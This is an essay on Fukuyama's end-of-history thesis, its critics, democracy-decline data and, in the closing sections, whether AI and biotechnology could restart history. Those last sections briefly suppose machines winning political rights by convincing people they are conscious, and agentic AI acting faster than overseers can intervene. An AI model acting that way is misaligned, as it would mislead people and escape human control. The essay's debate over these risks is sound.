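People may also want recognition for an identity more particular than being human. Fukuyama himself noted that economic development had not weakened the national feeling of French Canadians in Quebec, who already had equal rights. He called national recognition irrational because the division into nations is arbitrary. Even if it is, an arbitrary identity can matter more to someone than the one they share with everybody else. Fukuyama also conceded that a democracy needs some of this irrational attachment, since its citizens have to love it for being theirs.

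### The last man in a liberal democracy

Fukuyama devoted the last part of his book to asking whether equal recognition really satisfies people, the premise his argument depends on most. He considered two reasons to doubt that it does.

Critics on the left object that liberal democracy recognises equal people unequally. A poor man may have all his rights and still be invisible to his richer neighbours. Fukuyama granted this, but thought that societies could argue about how much inequality to allow without giving up liberal principles. He did not expect the argument to end because he believed, following Tocqueville, that people resent the remaining inequalities more as these become smaller. American cities made ordinary buses accessible to wheelchair users even though separate transport would have cost less, and he took this as a sign that the cities were protecting the riders' dignity as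 well as their comfort.

The objection from the right worried Fukuyama more than the objection from the left. It holds that liberal democracy recognises unequal people equally, an idea he took from Nietzsche. After a liberal revolution, a dissident who risked his life has the same rights as a man who worked for the secret police. Fukuyama recalled Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member. Recognition seems worth more when it is hard to get and comes from good judges. A physicist would rather have the respect of the best physicists than a favourable article in *Time*.

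Fukuyama turned Nietzsche's last man into the citizen of a liberal democracy who no longer wants to be better than anyone else. This citizen has learned from history that people once killed each other over whether to be Catholic or Protestant, and concludes that no cause is worth dying for, a view he calls tolerance. Fukuyama thought that democracy also encourages this detachment, because citizens who are not supposed to call one way of life better than another fall back on caring for their bodies. He observed that Americans felt entitled to criticise other people's smoking but not their religion or morals.

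Fukuyama accepted Nietzsche's psychology but not his hatred of democracy. Nietzsche thought that great achievements require aristocratic societies. Liberal democracies, Fukuyama argued, also need megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior, in order to survive. If nobody wanted to excel, they would have little art, dull industries and incompetent governments, and they could not defend themselves against more ambitious enemies. He concluded that they have to provide outlets for this desire.

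### Outlets for ambition

Business is the first outlet Fukuyama lists. Henry Ford and Andrew Carnegie had more money than they could spend, so he thought they were working for a kind of glory. He thought the Athenian general Alcibiades, who led his city into a disastrous invasion of Sicily, might have done better to build the first steam engine. Scientists compete for similar honours. Politicians can too, though voters and courts keep them from ruling as masters. Fukuyama thought only foreign policy still offered them anything like the recognition Churchill won.

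Other outlets have no purpose beyond the contest itself. Mountaineers from rich and peaceful countries recreate the hardship and risk of death that their ancestors faced in war, and once someone has climbed a peak, others climb it without oxygen. Fukuyama thought that for most of Europe the football World Cup had replaced war as the main outlet for national rivalry. He also borrowed Kojève's example of the Japanese tea ceremony, with its competing schools and masters. A few people would go to fight in poorer countries, which he thought was probably healthy for the democracies they left, though perhaps not for the countries where they fought.

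For most people, who will never found a company or climb Everest, Fukuyama recommended churches, unions, school boards and other associations, where members know one another and can work for something larger than themselves. But he also thought that individual rights and a mobile economy tend to weaken such groups in liberal societies.

These outlets can also fail to keep ambition harmless. Fukuyama thought one advantage of capitalism was that business could occupy restless people for a lifetime and so keep them out of politics. But Donald Trump, then a property developer whose "arrogant display" Fukuyama cited as an example of the excesses of freedom, went on to win the presidency twice.

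### Struggle for the sake of struggle

Fukuyama ended his 1989 essay by calling the end of history "a very sad time". He expected economic calculation and technical problem-solving to replace daring and idealism, and he suggested that the prospect of centuries of boredom might start history again. He develops this thought in the last chapter of the book, where he warns that people who cannot fight for a just cause, because an earlier generation has already won it, may fight against it. They would do so for the sake of struggle, and if they lived in peaceful and prosperous democracies, they would attack peace, prosperity and democracy.

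Fukuyama's examples are the crowds that welcomed war in August 1914 after a long peace, and the students who rebelled in Paris in 1968, although they were among the freest and most comfortable young people in the world. Neither case shows boredom bringing down a liberal democracy. Germany, Austria and Russia were monarchies in 1914, and the French government won a landslide election a few weeks after the 1968 revolt. But the crowds of 1914 suggest that comfort does not make people unwilling to fight.

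Fukuyama's warning is a problem for his own thesis. He wrote that people would rebel at becoming identical members of a universal state, and he called this the "contradiction" that liberal democracy had not yet solved. By his own definition, history is over only if no contradictions remain, so he could not agree with Kojève that the final state satisfies people completely. He ended up defending the more modest view that liberal democracy balances desire, reason and thymos better than any other form of government. This view is easier to believe, but it allows that the balance could be lost.

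The book closes by comparing history to a long wagon train on its way to a town. Some wagons get stuck or take a wrong turn, and attackers set a few on fire, but most seem to be heading for the same place. Fukuyama admitted that he could not know whether the travellers, after looking around the town, would find it inadequate and set out on a longer journey.

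## The return of history: objections to Fukuyama and his replies

Writers have announced the return of history many times since 1989, as Fukuyama expected. At the start of his 1989 essay, *The End of History*, he wrote that if Gorbachev lost power, or a new ayatollah proclaimed the millennium in the Middle East, commentators would scramble to declare a new era of conflict. He thought they had no way of telling an accident from an essential change. His best critics instead asked whether liberal democracy had run out of rivals, and what evidence would persuade Fukuyama that it had not.

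### A lull mistaken for a law

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist who had taught Fukuyama (Garfinkle, 2019, *Huntington's "Errors of Endism" at Thirty*), replied to him in the magazine's next issue. In *The Errors of Endism*, Huntington (1989) used the word "endism" for the belief that the Cold War, war itself or ideological conflict was over for good. He compared this belief with the previous year's fashionable theory that the United States was in decline. He argued that a mistaken belief in decline does little harm because it makes people try harder, whereas a mistaken belief in victory makes them relax.

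Huntington agreed that communism had lost its appeal but thought Fukuyama concluded too much from this. He argued that ideas can come back. In the 1950s economists favoured planning and few people defended free markets, but by the 1980s this had reversed. People who share an ideology can also fight over it. Nearly all Europeans were Christians in 1500, and Protestants and Catholics then killed one another for a century and a half. Huntington expected new ideologies too, because people always want to justify what they have. Communism had justified the power of intellectuals and bureaucrats, and if it was gone, they would find another doctrine to do so.

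Huntington also thought that societies were returning to their traditional cultures, and that liberal ideas had only ever been a minor theme in Russia and China. He developed this into a theory in *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996), where he argued that civilisations, such as the Western, Islamic and Chinese, are the largest groups with which people identify and that they outlast governments and ideologies. He expected the main conflicts of the future to occur along the borders between them. In 1989 he had asked why anyone should be confident that China would not expand as it industrialised, when Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all had. A billion Chinese who followed that pattern would "impose a lot of history on the rest of the world".

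Fukuyama's main answer was that democracy grew out of one culture but people in other cultures can use it. The examples of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan support this, since all three are established democracies outside the West, and most Taiwanese are of Chinese descent. Culture may make a form of government harder to build, but it doesn't determine which one a country will have. Still, Fukuyama wrote in 2018 that, for the moment, "it looks like Huntington is winning".

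Huntington's warning against treating the present as permanent has held up better than his theory of civilisations. He noted that two earlier waves of democratisation had partly reversed, and he thought some of the democracies created since 1974 would probably revert too. But the warning applies to every forecast, including his own. It gives a reason to doubt that liberal democracy is final, but it doesn't show what could replace it.

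### Derrida: an argument that cannot lose

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida, with whom Fukuyama had briefly studied in Paris, attacked him in *Specters of Marx* (1993). Derrida noticed how often people were repeating that Marx was dead, and thought they did so to reassure themselves. He saw the celebrations of liberalism's victory as an exorcism, in which people were trying to get rid of Marx's spirit by declaring it dead, not reporting a death that had already happened.

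His more damaging objection, as *The Spectre Returns* (2026) summarises it, is that facts can support Fukuyama's thesis but never count against it, because Fukuyama treats the end of history sometimes as an event and sometimes as an ideal. If someone points to poverty or violence in a liberal democracy, Fukuyama can answer that the country has not yet lived up to the ideal. If a communist government falls, he counts the event as support for the ideal.

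Fukuyama can reasonably separate an ideal from its practice, since hypocrites in a church do not refute its morality. But he cannot make the distinction only when it helps him. East Germans who fled to the West had lived under communism, so their flight was evidence against communism as an ideal and not only against the men who ran it. By the same standard, if people who have lived under liberal democracy for generations knowingly choose something else, that is evidence against liberal democracy. The choice has to be a knowing one, because someone who votes for lower prices may have no quarrel with courts or elections. Derrida's objection is therefore best read as a demand that Fukuyama judge both systems by the same standard of evidence, which would make his thesis testable.

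### Capitalism's unfinished quarrels

Derrida also denied that the liberal world was in good health. He listed ten "plagues", including unemployment, foreign debt, the arms trade and wars between ethnic groups, and wrote that the outlook for capitalism had never been so "dark, threatening, and threatened".

Critics on the left can answer that inequality is a contradiction in Fukuyama's sense, one that could bring the liberal system down. If rich people can use their money to block any reform that would make them less rich, inequality will keep growing and no elected government will be able to stop it. Byrnes (2026) makes the related charge in *Francis Fukuyama’s Failures of Imagination* that Fukuyama can see the system's flaws but cannot take seriously the kind of politics that might correct them.

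Fukuyama has partly conceded this point since 1989. In a 2018 interview with the British magazine *New Statesman*, he said that socialism ought to come back if it meant programmes to redistribute income and wealth. His thesis allows for such redistribution. If a more radical socialist programme succeeded, it would refute his claim that modern societies end up capitalist, but not his claim about the best form of government, because most socialists in rich countries want to keep elections and civil rights.

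### Rich autocracies

Other critics thought that liberal democracy already had a working rival in authoritarian capitalism. *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (Gat, 2007) argued that people had misread the twentieth century. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War because a planned economy could not cope with the information age. But Germany and Japan had combined capitalism with authoritarian or totalitarian rule, and their economies had not failed. Gat thought they lost because they were medium-sized countries fighting a much larger coalition. The decisive member was the United States, which was stronger than the next two powers combined throughout the century. Gat attributed this partly to luck, because the heirs of English liberalism happened to settle a vast, habitable and thinly populated territory. They also built liberal societies in Canada and Australia, but nobody would have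 expected those countries to rescue Europe alone.

Gat thought American power also distorts the peacetime evidence. Since 1945, capitalist dictatorships have tended to become democracies once they grew rich enough. But these were small and medium-sized countries in an American-led world, with no rich authoritarian power to imitate or turn to for help. China is large enough to resist American influence. Gat concluded that nobody would know whether an advanced economy requires democracy until China's economy was advanced.

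This argument weakens Fukuyama's case, which relied on the defeat of fascism, because a war that the larger side won reveals little about which form of government suits people best. Gat's argument is less convincing about the later cases. The American government supported dictators in South Korea and the Philippines for decades, and helped ease them out only after large crowds had turned against them. American influence does not explain why people wanted these governments gone, though it may have affected how they fell.

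Kagan (2008), an American foreign-policy writer, added in *Ideology's Rude Return* that the autocrats had convictions as well as power. He wrote of Russian and Chinese leaders that "They believe in autocracy", disputing a common assumption that they had become pragmatists when they stopped believing in communism. In his account, they see strong central government as a virtue and democracies as weak. Fukuyama answered that August, after Russian troops had invaded Georgia, that democracy and capitalism still had no real competitors. He counted an ideology as a rival only if it could appeal to people in other countries, and a Russian official's belief that Russia needs a strong ruler offers nothing to someone in Brazil.

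### Twenty years of decline

Gat and Kagan were writing just as democracy stopped spreading. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) records the twentieth consecutive year of declining global freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, scores each country out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Outside analysts propose the scores and expert advisers check them, as the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026) explains. In 2025, freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35. The United States' score fell by 3 points, for a total decline of 12 since 2005.

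Most established democracies have nevertheless survived. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since, and nine Partly Free countries have become Free. Freedom House counted 60 Free countries when Huntington wrote in 1989. The Partly Free countries fared worst, with 19 becoming Not Free, about twice as many as became Free. If modernisation were steadily turning half-free countries into democracies, its effect should have appeared in this group. Wars and coups explain some of the falls to Not Free, but elected leaders who dismantled their own institutions explain most of the others.

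Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a bleaker account in *Democracy Report 2026*, produced for the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg. The institute collects ratings from over 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and how well courts and legislatures restrain the government. At the end of 2025 the institute counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Only 31 of the democracies were liberal, according to Democracy Without Borders, and for the first time in over fifty years the United States was not among them. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

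How bad the decline looks depends on how countries are weighted. The average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995, and its score is 10 per cent below the 2012 peak. Weighted by population, democracy is back to its 1978 level, because it has declined more in populous countries. When Nord and colleagues weight countries by the size of their economies, democracy is at its lowest level in more than fifty years. However, this last measure would fall whenever China's economy grew faster than the others, even if no country's government changed.

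India affects the population figures most. Nord and colleagues count it as an autocracy, and Indians make up about 18 percentage points of the 74 per cent of humanity living in autocracies. Freedom House is less severe and calls India Partly Free. Its decision in 2021 to move India out of the Free group accounts for most of the fall in the share of people living in Free countries, from 46 to 21 per cent in two decades according to its press release.

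Both organisations rely on experts' judgements, which pessimism might bias. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Some later events are hard to attribute to experts' pessimism. Officers overthrew the government of Madagascar in 2025, and El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits.

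These figures are strong evidence against the hope that democracy would keep spreading after communism fell. They are much weaker evidence about ideals, because they mostly record what generals, presidents and police have done. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, armed men stormed the election commission's office and destroyed the ballots, which doesn't show that the voters had found a better principle of government.

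### What people say they want

Surveys give more direct evidence of people's ideals. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, 77 per cent of people in the median country thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, but 59 per cent were dissatisfied with how democracy was working at home. Afrobarometer, an African survey network, reported in 2024 that two-thirds of people in 39 countries preferred democracy to any other kind of government, but more than half would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power.

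These people seem to share Fukuyama's ideal and to be disappointed by the practice, though "democracy" can mean many things. In 2021 the Chinese government published a paper called *China: Democracy That Works*. The title suggests that China's leaders have no rival ideal that they trust to win people over under its own name. It also shows how little people may be committing to when they say in a survey that democracy is best. They may mean honest officials and steady growth, and care little about having a political opposition.

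China comes closest to being a rival in Fukuyama's sense. Its leader, Xi Jinping, said in 2017 that it offered "a new option" for countries that wanted to develop fast and stay independent. A few weeks later he said China would not export its model or ask others to copy it. The Chinese Communist Party has nevertheless helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains members of six African ruling parties. In 2014, when Viktor Orbán announced as prime minister of Hungary that he was building an "illiberal state", he named China among the successful countries to learn from.

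Ordinary people seem less keen on the Chinese model. Between 2019 and 2021 Afrobarometer asked people in 34 countries which foreign country was the best model for their own country's development, and 33 per cent chose the United States and 22 per cent China. Those who chose China may also admire its railways without wanting its courts. Governments have bought China's surveillance cameras and studied its internet controls, but no country has adopted Chinese-style communist one-party rule since 1989.

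Autocracies as a group also do not govern well enough to be an attractive model. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More Autocracies Worldwide* (2026) classes 56 per cent of the 137 countries it covers as autocracies, and finds them more corrupt than the democracies and worse at making effective policy. China may do better than most autocracies, but other countries can use it as a model only if they can reproduce its system.

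A more likely rival is the leader who keeps elections but removes the limits on what a majority may do. Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, won re-election by an enormous margin in 2024 after imprisoning tens of thousands of suspected gang members, many without trial. His voters knew what they were choosing. Their choice would be evidence of a new ideal only if they think government without such limits is better in general, and it is unclear whether they do or just wanted an emergency measure to reduce murders.

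### Has Fukuyama rewritten his thesis?

Fukuyama's memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, came out in September 2026. He has said he chose the title because readers had ignored his 1992 book's warning that democracy might break down because of stresses within the liberal order. According to Speckmann's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), Fukuyama now describes extremists on the right and left as rebels against the "flattened horizons" of liberal societies. He thinks populists are angrier about a lack of respect than about a lack of money.

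Reviewers disagree about whether this is what Fukuyama said in 1992. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man*, the economist Benn Steil calls it an "opportunistic twisting" of a passing speculation. Steil argues that Fukuyama suggested only that people might some day rebel out of boredom, and is now reinterpreting the book to save a thesis that events have refuted. By contrast, in Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama Is Welcoming History Back* (2026), Matt McManus, who writes from the left and dislikes much of Fukuyama's politics, thinks Fukuyama explained the origins of right-wing populism in the book, long before Trump.

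The 1992 text does not support Steil's charge. In the chapter *Perfect Rights and Defective Duties*, Fukuyama argued that liberal societies depend on families, congregations and patriotism, which liberal principles cannot create and tend to weaken. On his account, husbands and wives who regard marriage as a contract will leave when it becomes more of a burden than they expected, and nobody has a reason to die for a state whose only purpose is to keep him alive. He concluded that liberal democracies "are not self-sufficient", a source of stress within the liberal order that is unrelated to boredom. In the next chapter he wrote that dissatisfaction arises "precisely where democracy has triumphed most completely". McCarney, an early reader on the left, denied that one could read the book as announcing liberal democracy's definitive victory, so Fukuyama did not invent this interpretation in 2026.

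McManus, though, overstates how well the book predicted events. Fukuyama did consider a view he found in Aristotle, that every form of government has flaws which eventually make people want another. Societies of comfortable last men and of violent "first men" might then alternate for ever. He doubted this, because the world wars had shown the results of fighting for glory and because he did not think the world as a whole could give up the prosperity that science brings for long. He saw no surplus of dangerous ambition in America, only anxious graduates on their way to law school, and Western Europe seemed to him "quite satisfied with what it is and will be".

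Fukuyama also expected different rebels from the populists in Speckmann's account, who complain that other people look down on them. In 1992 he was thinking of ambitious people and comfortable students who had everything except danger. He still used this explanation in 2025, when he told Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* that American students who camped out for the Palestinians wanted others to see them struggling for justice.

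This difference matters more to the thesis than who foresaw what. People who want equal respect are asking liberal democracy to keep its promise, so their anger is not an argument against the ideal, whereas people who want to be recognised as superior have rejected that promise. An angry vote may come from either motive, and election results seldom show which.

The American elections of November 2026 leave the same uncertainty. In *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*, Dalmia (2026) asked Fukuyama to rate his happiness from 1 to 10 after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. He answered "definitely a 10". He thought many former Trump voters had switched sides mainly because of inflation, tariffs and war, though a full explanation would need more analysis. If he is right, Americans showed that they could still punish a government at the polls. This fits the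 judgement of Nord and colleagues, eight months earlier, that elections were the part of American democracy that had so far held steady. But people who vote against high prices are not necessarily defending the courts, and they may vote against the Democrats next time for the same reason.

### What would prove him wrong

Fukuyama has named an outcome that would refute him. When Walker asked what more China would have to do, Fukuyama replied that in another fifty years it would have to be the leading power, as the United States once was, with everybody wanting to emulate it. "And we're halfway there, I must say," he added, blaming the failures of American democracy as well as China's success. This test is harder and runs longer than the one in his 2018 *New Statesman* interview, where he said China would have a real argument if in thirty years it was bigger than the United States, richer than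 before and still holding together.

It is still a real test, which answers the charge that no evidence could count against Fukuyama. But it sets too high a standard for China. Fukuyama thought that liberal democracy had won in 1989, even though not everybody wanted to emulate the United States. If a third of the world freely preferred another system and kept it for generations, liberal democracy would no longer be the only serious ideal. The test also overlooks Huntington's possibility that different peoples might settle permanently on different forms of government. China might win few admirers while liberal democracy lost many of its own, and Fukuyama would then be wrong even though no rival system had won.

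Different findings would refute different parts of what he has claimed:

- **Modernisation leads towards democracy.** This fails if China and other large countries become as rich and educated as Western Europe and stay authoritarian for generations. The record of the Partly Free countries is already some evidence against it.
- **Liberal democracy has no rival as an ideal.** This fails if many people in different cultures, who know both systems and are free to choose, prefer another on principle. There is no clear case so far, though elected strongmen may provide one.
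- **Equal recognition satisfies people well enough.** This fails if citizens who are prosperous, secure and respected give up equality because they dislike it.

Events in China could settle the question about modernisation, but they would show little about whether equal recognition satisfies people who already have it. Denmark, which is near the top of V-Dem's index, is the best place to look for that. If its citizens grew tired of being equals, poverty, tyranny or a failure to put the ideal into practice could not explain it.

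## AI as the restart of history

We can learn from Denmark whether equal recognition satisfies people only if human nature stays roughly the same. Fukuyama gave up that assumption in his 1999 article "Second Thoughts". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, he still saw no workable alternative to liberal democracy and markets, and he did not think that Russia's stalled reforms or the Asian financial crisis counted against his argument. He thought its "true weakness" was that history cannot end while science continues, and he expected scientists to be able to change human nature within a few generations.

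Fukuyama's thesis had always relied on human nature staying the same. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that revolutionaries from France to Cambodia failed because people would not become what the plan required. Socialists, for example, needed citizens to care about distant strangers as much as about their own families. But the revolutionaries had only crude tools for changing people, such as labour camps. Rulers who could alter behaviour with drugs or genetic engineering might succeed, and the people they altered might be content under a government that nobody today would accept. Fukuyama wrote in 1999 that a "posthuman history" would then begin.

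The biologist E. O. Wilson replied to Fukuyama that moral objections would probably keep people from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancements. Robin Fox, a social theorist, thought Fukuyama's argument had an older weakness, because it treated a few thousand years out of millions as history. Nietzsche had made a similar point when he counted two thousand years as thirty-four consecutive lifetimes. Their point is a good reason to distrust any claim about a final form of society, though it doesn't show what might come next.

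### Factor X and equal rights

Fukuyama considered four developments: better knowledge of the genetic causes of behaviour, drugs that change mood and attention, longer lives, and genetic engineering. Prozac matters to his theory because it acts on serotonin, a brain chemical he linked to self-esteem. He noted that a monkey's serotonin rises when it becomes the dominant male. If the desire for recognition drives history, a pill that gave people self-respect without anyone's recognition could remove that motive. Longer lives might also slow historical change. He thought people form their view of the world by about thirty and rarely change it, so societies adapt when one generation replaces another. People who lived to 150 would keep their opinions and stay in their jobs for longer.

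Genetic engineering worried Fukuyama most, because an altered person's descendants inherit the change. He used "Factor X" to mean whatever remains of a human being once we set aside accidental features such as skin colour, class and talent. He argued that Factor X entitles everyone to the same basic respect, and described it as a combination of traits that includes reason, moral choice, consciousness and the human range of emotions.

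On Fukuyama's account, equal rights spread as people discovered that the excluded groups had Factor X too. In 1776 women and black Americans had no political rights because white men wrongly believed that they lacked the necessary abilities. Near the end of his life Thomas Jefferson wrote that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. Genetic engineering could make such people. Rich parents would probably buy the improvements first, and after some generations their descendants might really be more capable than everyone else. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama therefore named equality as the likely first victim of the movement to improve human beings through technology.

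The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, denied that equal rights depend on a shared essence. Liberal democracies have never assumed that all people have equal abilities, and Bostrom argued that excluding someone for having a different essence would be like excluding them for their sex or skin colour. He is right about what people would owe one another, but Fukuyama was also predicting how they would behave, and history supports his prediction. Fukuyama told Walker that medieval aristocrats were taller than the poor because they ate better, and that this visible difference strengthened the belief that aristocrats ought to rule. In a world of engineered elites, equal rights could be as justified as they are now but much harder to defend.

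The In These Times review *All Too Human* found a different flaw. Fukuyama warned that the genome is so intricate that changing any part will have unintended effects. If so, engineers will not get far with traits such as memory or competitiveness, and the posthuman elite will not appear. Progress has been slow. By 2025, the only known children born with edited genes were three in China, in 2018 and 2019. Fukuyama said he had expected biotechnology to matter more than the internet, but that the internet had turned out far more disruptive than he imagined.

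### From genes to machines

In 2002 Fukuyama did not include computers among his worries, because he thought information technology spread power and did so little social harm that governments were right to regulate it lightly. By 2025 he thought it had spread power too widely, since anyone could publish and no source of facts had authority any longer. He found it hard to see how democracy could work among people who do not agree on what has happened.

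He also gave Walker a broader version of his exception. Technology in general drives history, he said, so history cannot end unless technological development does. In the nineteenth century, for instance, mass production required large organisations and so favoured centralised government.

New technology restarts history in Fukuyama's sense only if it changes what people want or makes liberal democracy unworkable. People invented the dishwasher and the jet engine without needing a new idea of government, and by Fukuyama's account liberal democracy has suited societies from the age of sail to the age of the microchip. The loss of shared facts could make it unworkable, because voters cannot punish a government for unemployment if they disagree about how many people have jobs.

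Fukuyama was sure that AI would have huge consequences but would not say what they would be. He remarked that Thomas Edison would have foreseen almost none of the uses of electricity. But he expected institutions to fall further behind AI than they had behind earlier inventions, because AI moves faster.

Fukuyama doubted that AI systems have Factor X. An engineer can build a robot that pulls its hand from a flame because a sensor reports the heat, and the robot need not feel pain. Behaviour therefore does not reveal whether a machine has feelings, and Fukuyama knew of no other way to find out. Walker suggested that machines might win political rights anyway, if they convinced enough people that they were conscious. That would badly strain democracy, since the principle of one person, one vote means little if anyone can copy a voter. But Fukuyama thought the main issue was power. He suspected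 that people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, whether or not the machines felt anything.

In June 2025 Fukuyama went further, writing in *Delegation and Destruction*, carried by RealClearBooks, that learning more about AI had made him better appreciate its real dangers. Some come from people who use it to fake videos, raid bank accounts or attack power grids. The other comes from agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. He summarized that danger in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*: "We are going to ...".

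Fukuyama had studied delegation in armies and companies for decades. A general far from the front does not know what a lieutenant can see, so a good army lets the lieutenant decide. Toyota let any worker on the assembly line stop it by pulling a cord. Organisations work badly if they refuse to delegate, but they lose some control when they do. In 2013 he proposed that the amount of authority handed over should depend on the ability of the people who receive it. Economists at the US central bank can be given a great deal, while airport screeners need simple instructions. Under this rule, machines would be given more authority as they become more capable. But the rule works for economists because their superiors also have some idea of what the economists are trying to do, and a machine's ability alone does not assure us of what it is trying to do.

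Talk of an existential threat is a wild exaggeration, according to a comment signed by Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, at Persuasion, the online magazine that published the essay. Kaplan wrote that AI systems have no desires, so they cannot turn on anyone, and that the danger comes from people who misuse them. This doesn't answer the worry about delegation, because a subordinate with no desires can still carry out an order in a way nobody intended, and too quickly for anyone to step in.

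In *We Need an AI Regulator* (2026), Fukuyama calls for regulating AI, as he did for biotechnology in 2002. A reader replied, also in Persuasion, that licences, advance approval of models and emergency powers could make democracies govern more like their authoritarian rivals. Licensing need not have this effect, since democracies have licensed medicines for generations without becoming dictatorships. The objection is stronger where officials can cite national security and keep their reasons secret.

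### Cowen's bubble

Fukuyama asks whether liberal democracy will remain the best form of government after AI. The economist Tyler Cowen uses "history" more loosely, to mean living through upheaval, and draws practical advice from its return. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he observed that during his lifetime American power had kept Americans fairly safe and there had been no radical technological change, so almost all of them had lived in a bubble "outside of history".

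Cowen argued that AI ends the second of these conditions and that wars over Ukraine or Taiwan may end the first. Nobody can foresee what follows. The printing press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw this, yet anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. Cowen concluded that people should be radically agnostic about AI. In his view, human extinction is one distant possibility among many, and it will seem more likely the longer someone argues about it, because destruction is easier to describe than a world that works.

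Cowen argued that the calm was ending anyway, so people could choose only between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. If Americans waited, he thought, the Chinese might take the lead, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he also supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The Hoover Institution's *Why Tyler Cowen Isn’t Worried About AI* (March 2026) reported that he was optimistic about AI in universities and not worried about its effect on work.

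The bubble is American, as Cowen acknowledged. A Chinese woman born in 1950 has lived outside it, through a famine, the Cultural Revolution and the fastest industrialisation on record. Her experience weakens his suggestion that hardly anyone is prepared for such change, since hundreds of millions of people have already been through something like it.

### Is uncertainty a reason for calm?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argues, people would not be reassured by being unable to predict what it would do.

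Alexander considered three possible improvements to Cowen's argument and rejected them all. The first is that no major invention has ever killed everyone, so this one probably won't. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, and uncertainty gives no reason to prefer one comparison over the other. The second is to list a hundred things the aliens could want and give each a 1 per cent chance. But the items are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimated danger by making the list longer. The third is to treat the danger as zero until there is proof. Alexander recalled that some doctors did this early in the Covid pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus passed between people.

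Alexander's own estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he challenged Cowen to name a figure. He added that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. This rule has the same defect as the list of a hundred possibilities, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone equally ignorant of whether a ball is red, blue or green cannot give each colour a 50 per cent chance. Alexander does not need the rule, since his main point is only that ignorance does not make a danger small.

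Cowen's agnosticism also undermines his own optimism. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, yet he says nobody can forecast this kind of change. If he bases his expectation on the record of fire and printing, he is arguing from a comparison, and others may argue from different ones.

Alexander did not really answer Cowen's argument that the calm is over with or without AI. This is the stronger half of Cowen's essay, because if the calm can't be kept, the case for leaving it behind doesn't depend on predicting what comes next. But the argument supports going ahead with AI only if going slower gains nothing. A country that faces a war over Taiwan and a new technology at once might reasonably prefer to deal with them one at a time. Whether it can depends on what China would do during the delay, and it is possible to gather evidence about that.

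### Thiel and the missing progress

A Council on Foreign Relations article by Benn Steil traces how the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, moved from accepting Fukuyama's thesis to rejecting it. In a public conversation in 2012, Thiel told Fukuyama that the end of history seemed to him "very much true today", because globalisation was spreading the political standards of rich countries. This displeased him, because he thought innovation and growth in those countries had been slowing since the late 1960s. He held that restraining technology to protect people would impoverish and enslave them, and in 2009 he had called Fukuyama's fears about biotechnology "hysterical".

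By 2024 Thiel was saying that Fukuyama's book had "got it completely wrong", and he gave China as his reason. He suggested that the end of history had ended in about 2017, when Xi Jinping effectively became president for life. The two men appeared together again in June 2026 at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where Fukuyama defended democratic institutions against Donald Trump and Thiel blamed the far left for American democracy's troubles.

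Thiel's first position fits Fukuyama's exception surprisingly well. If technology drives history, history should look finished during a long technological slowdown, and Thiel complained of such a slowdown in the same years in which he accepted the thesis. His change of mind fits less well, because he gave a political reason rather than a technological one. Someone could think that history has returned because of Xi without expecting AI to change much, or expect AI to change everything and regard Xi as a passing problem.

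### Hammond's Hegelian account

The economist Samuel Hammond has tried to fit AI into a full philosophy of history. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024), he begins with how children learn norms from other people. To follow a norm, they have to watch and correct themselves, which is the beginning of reason. For most of history, people reasoned within customs they took for granted. In the Enlightenment, they began to question the customs themselves. They stopped accepting authority that had no good justification, and built states on law and public debate. Hammond therefore thinks history has a direction without any hidden force driving it, because people who reason can plan their institutions.

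He thinks that liberal capitalism may have been the end of this process, but its success did not last. Insurance and welfare states took over jobs that religions and close communities had once done. People then threw off inherited constraints one by one in the name of authenticity, although, as Hegel taught, nobody becomes a free person without being recognized by others. AI could help or make matters worse. Automatic tutors might make one-room schools practical again, and instant translation might let small cultures keep their languages. But people might also edit their own desires, as users of the weight-loss drug Ozempic already do with their appetite, or withdraw into virtual worlds.

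Because human reason developed among other people, Hammond expects that AI with real reason will need a similar upbringing. He suggests that if its trainers taught it to recognise human beings as equal subjects, cooperating with them would be part of what it is, and it would have no motive to push them aside.

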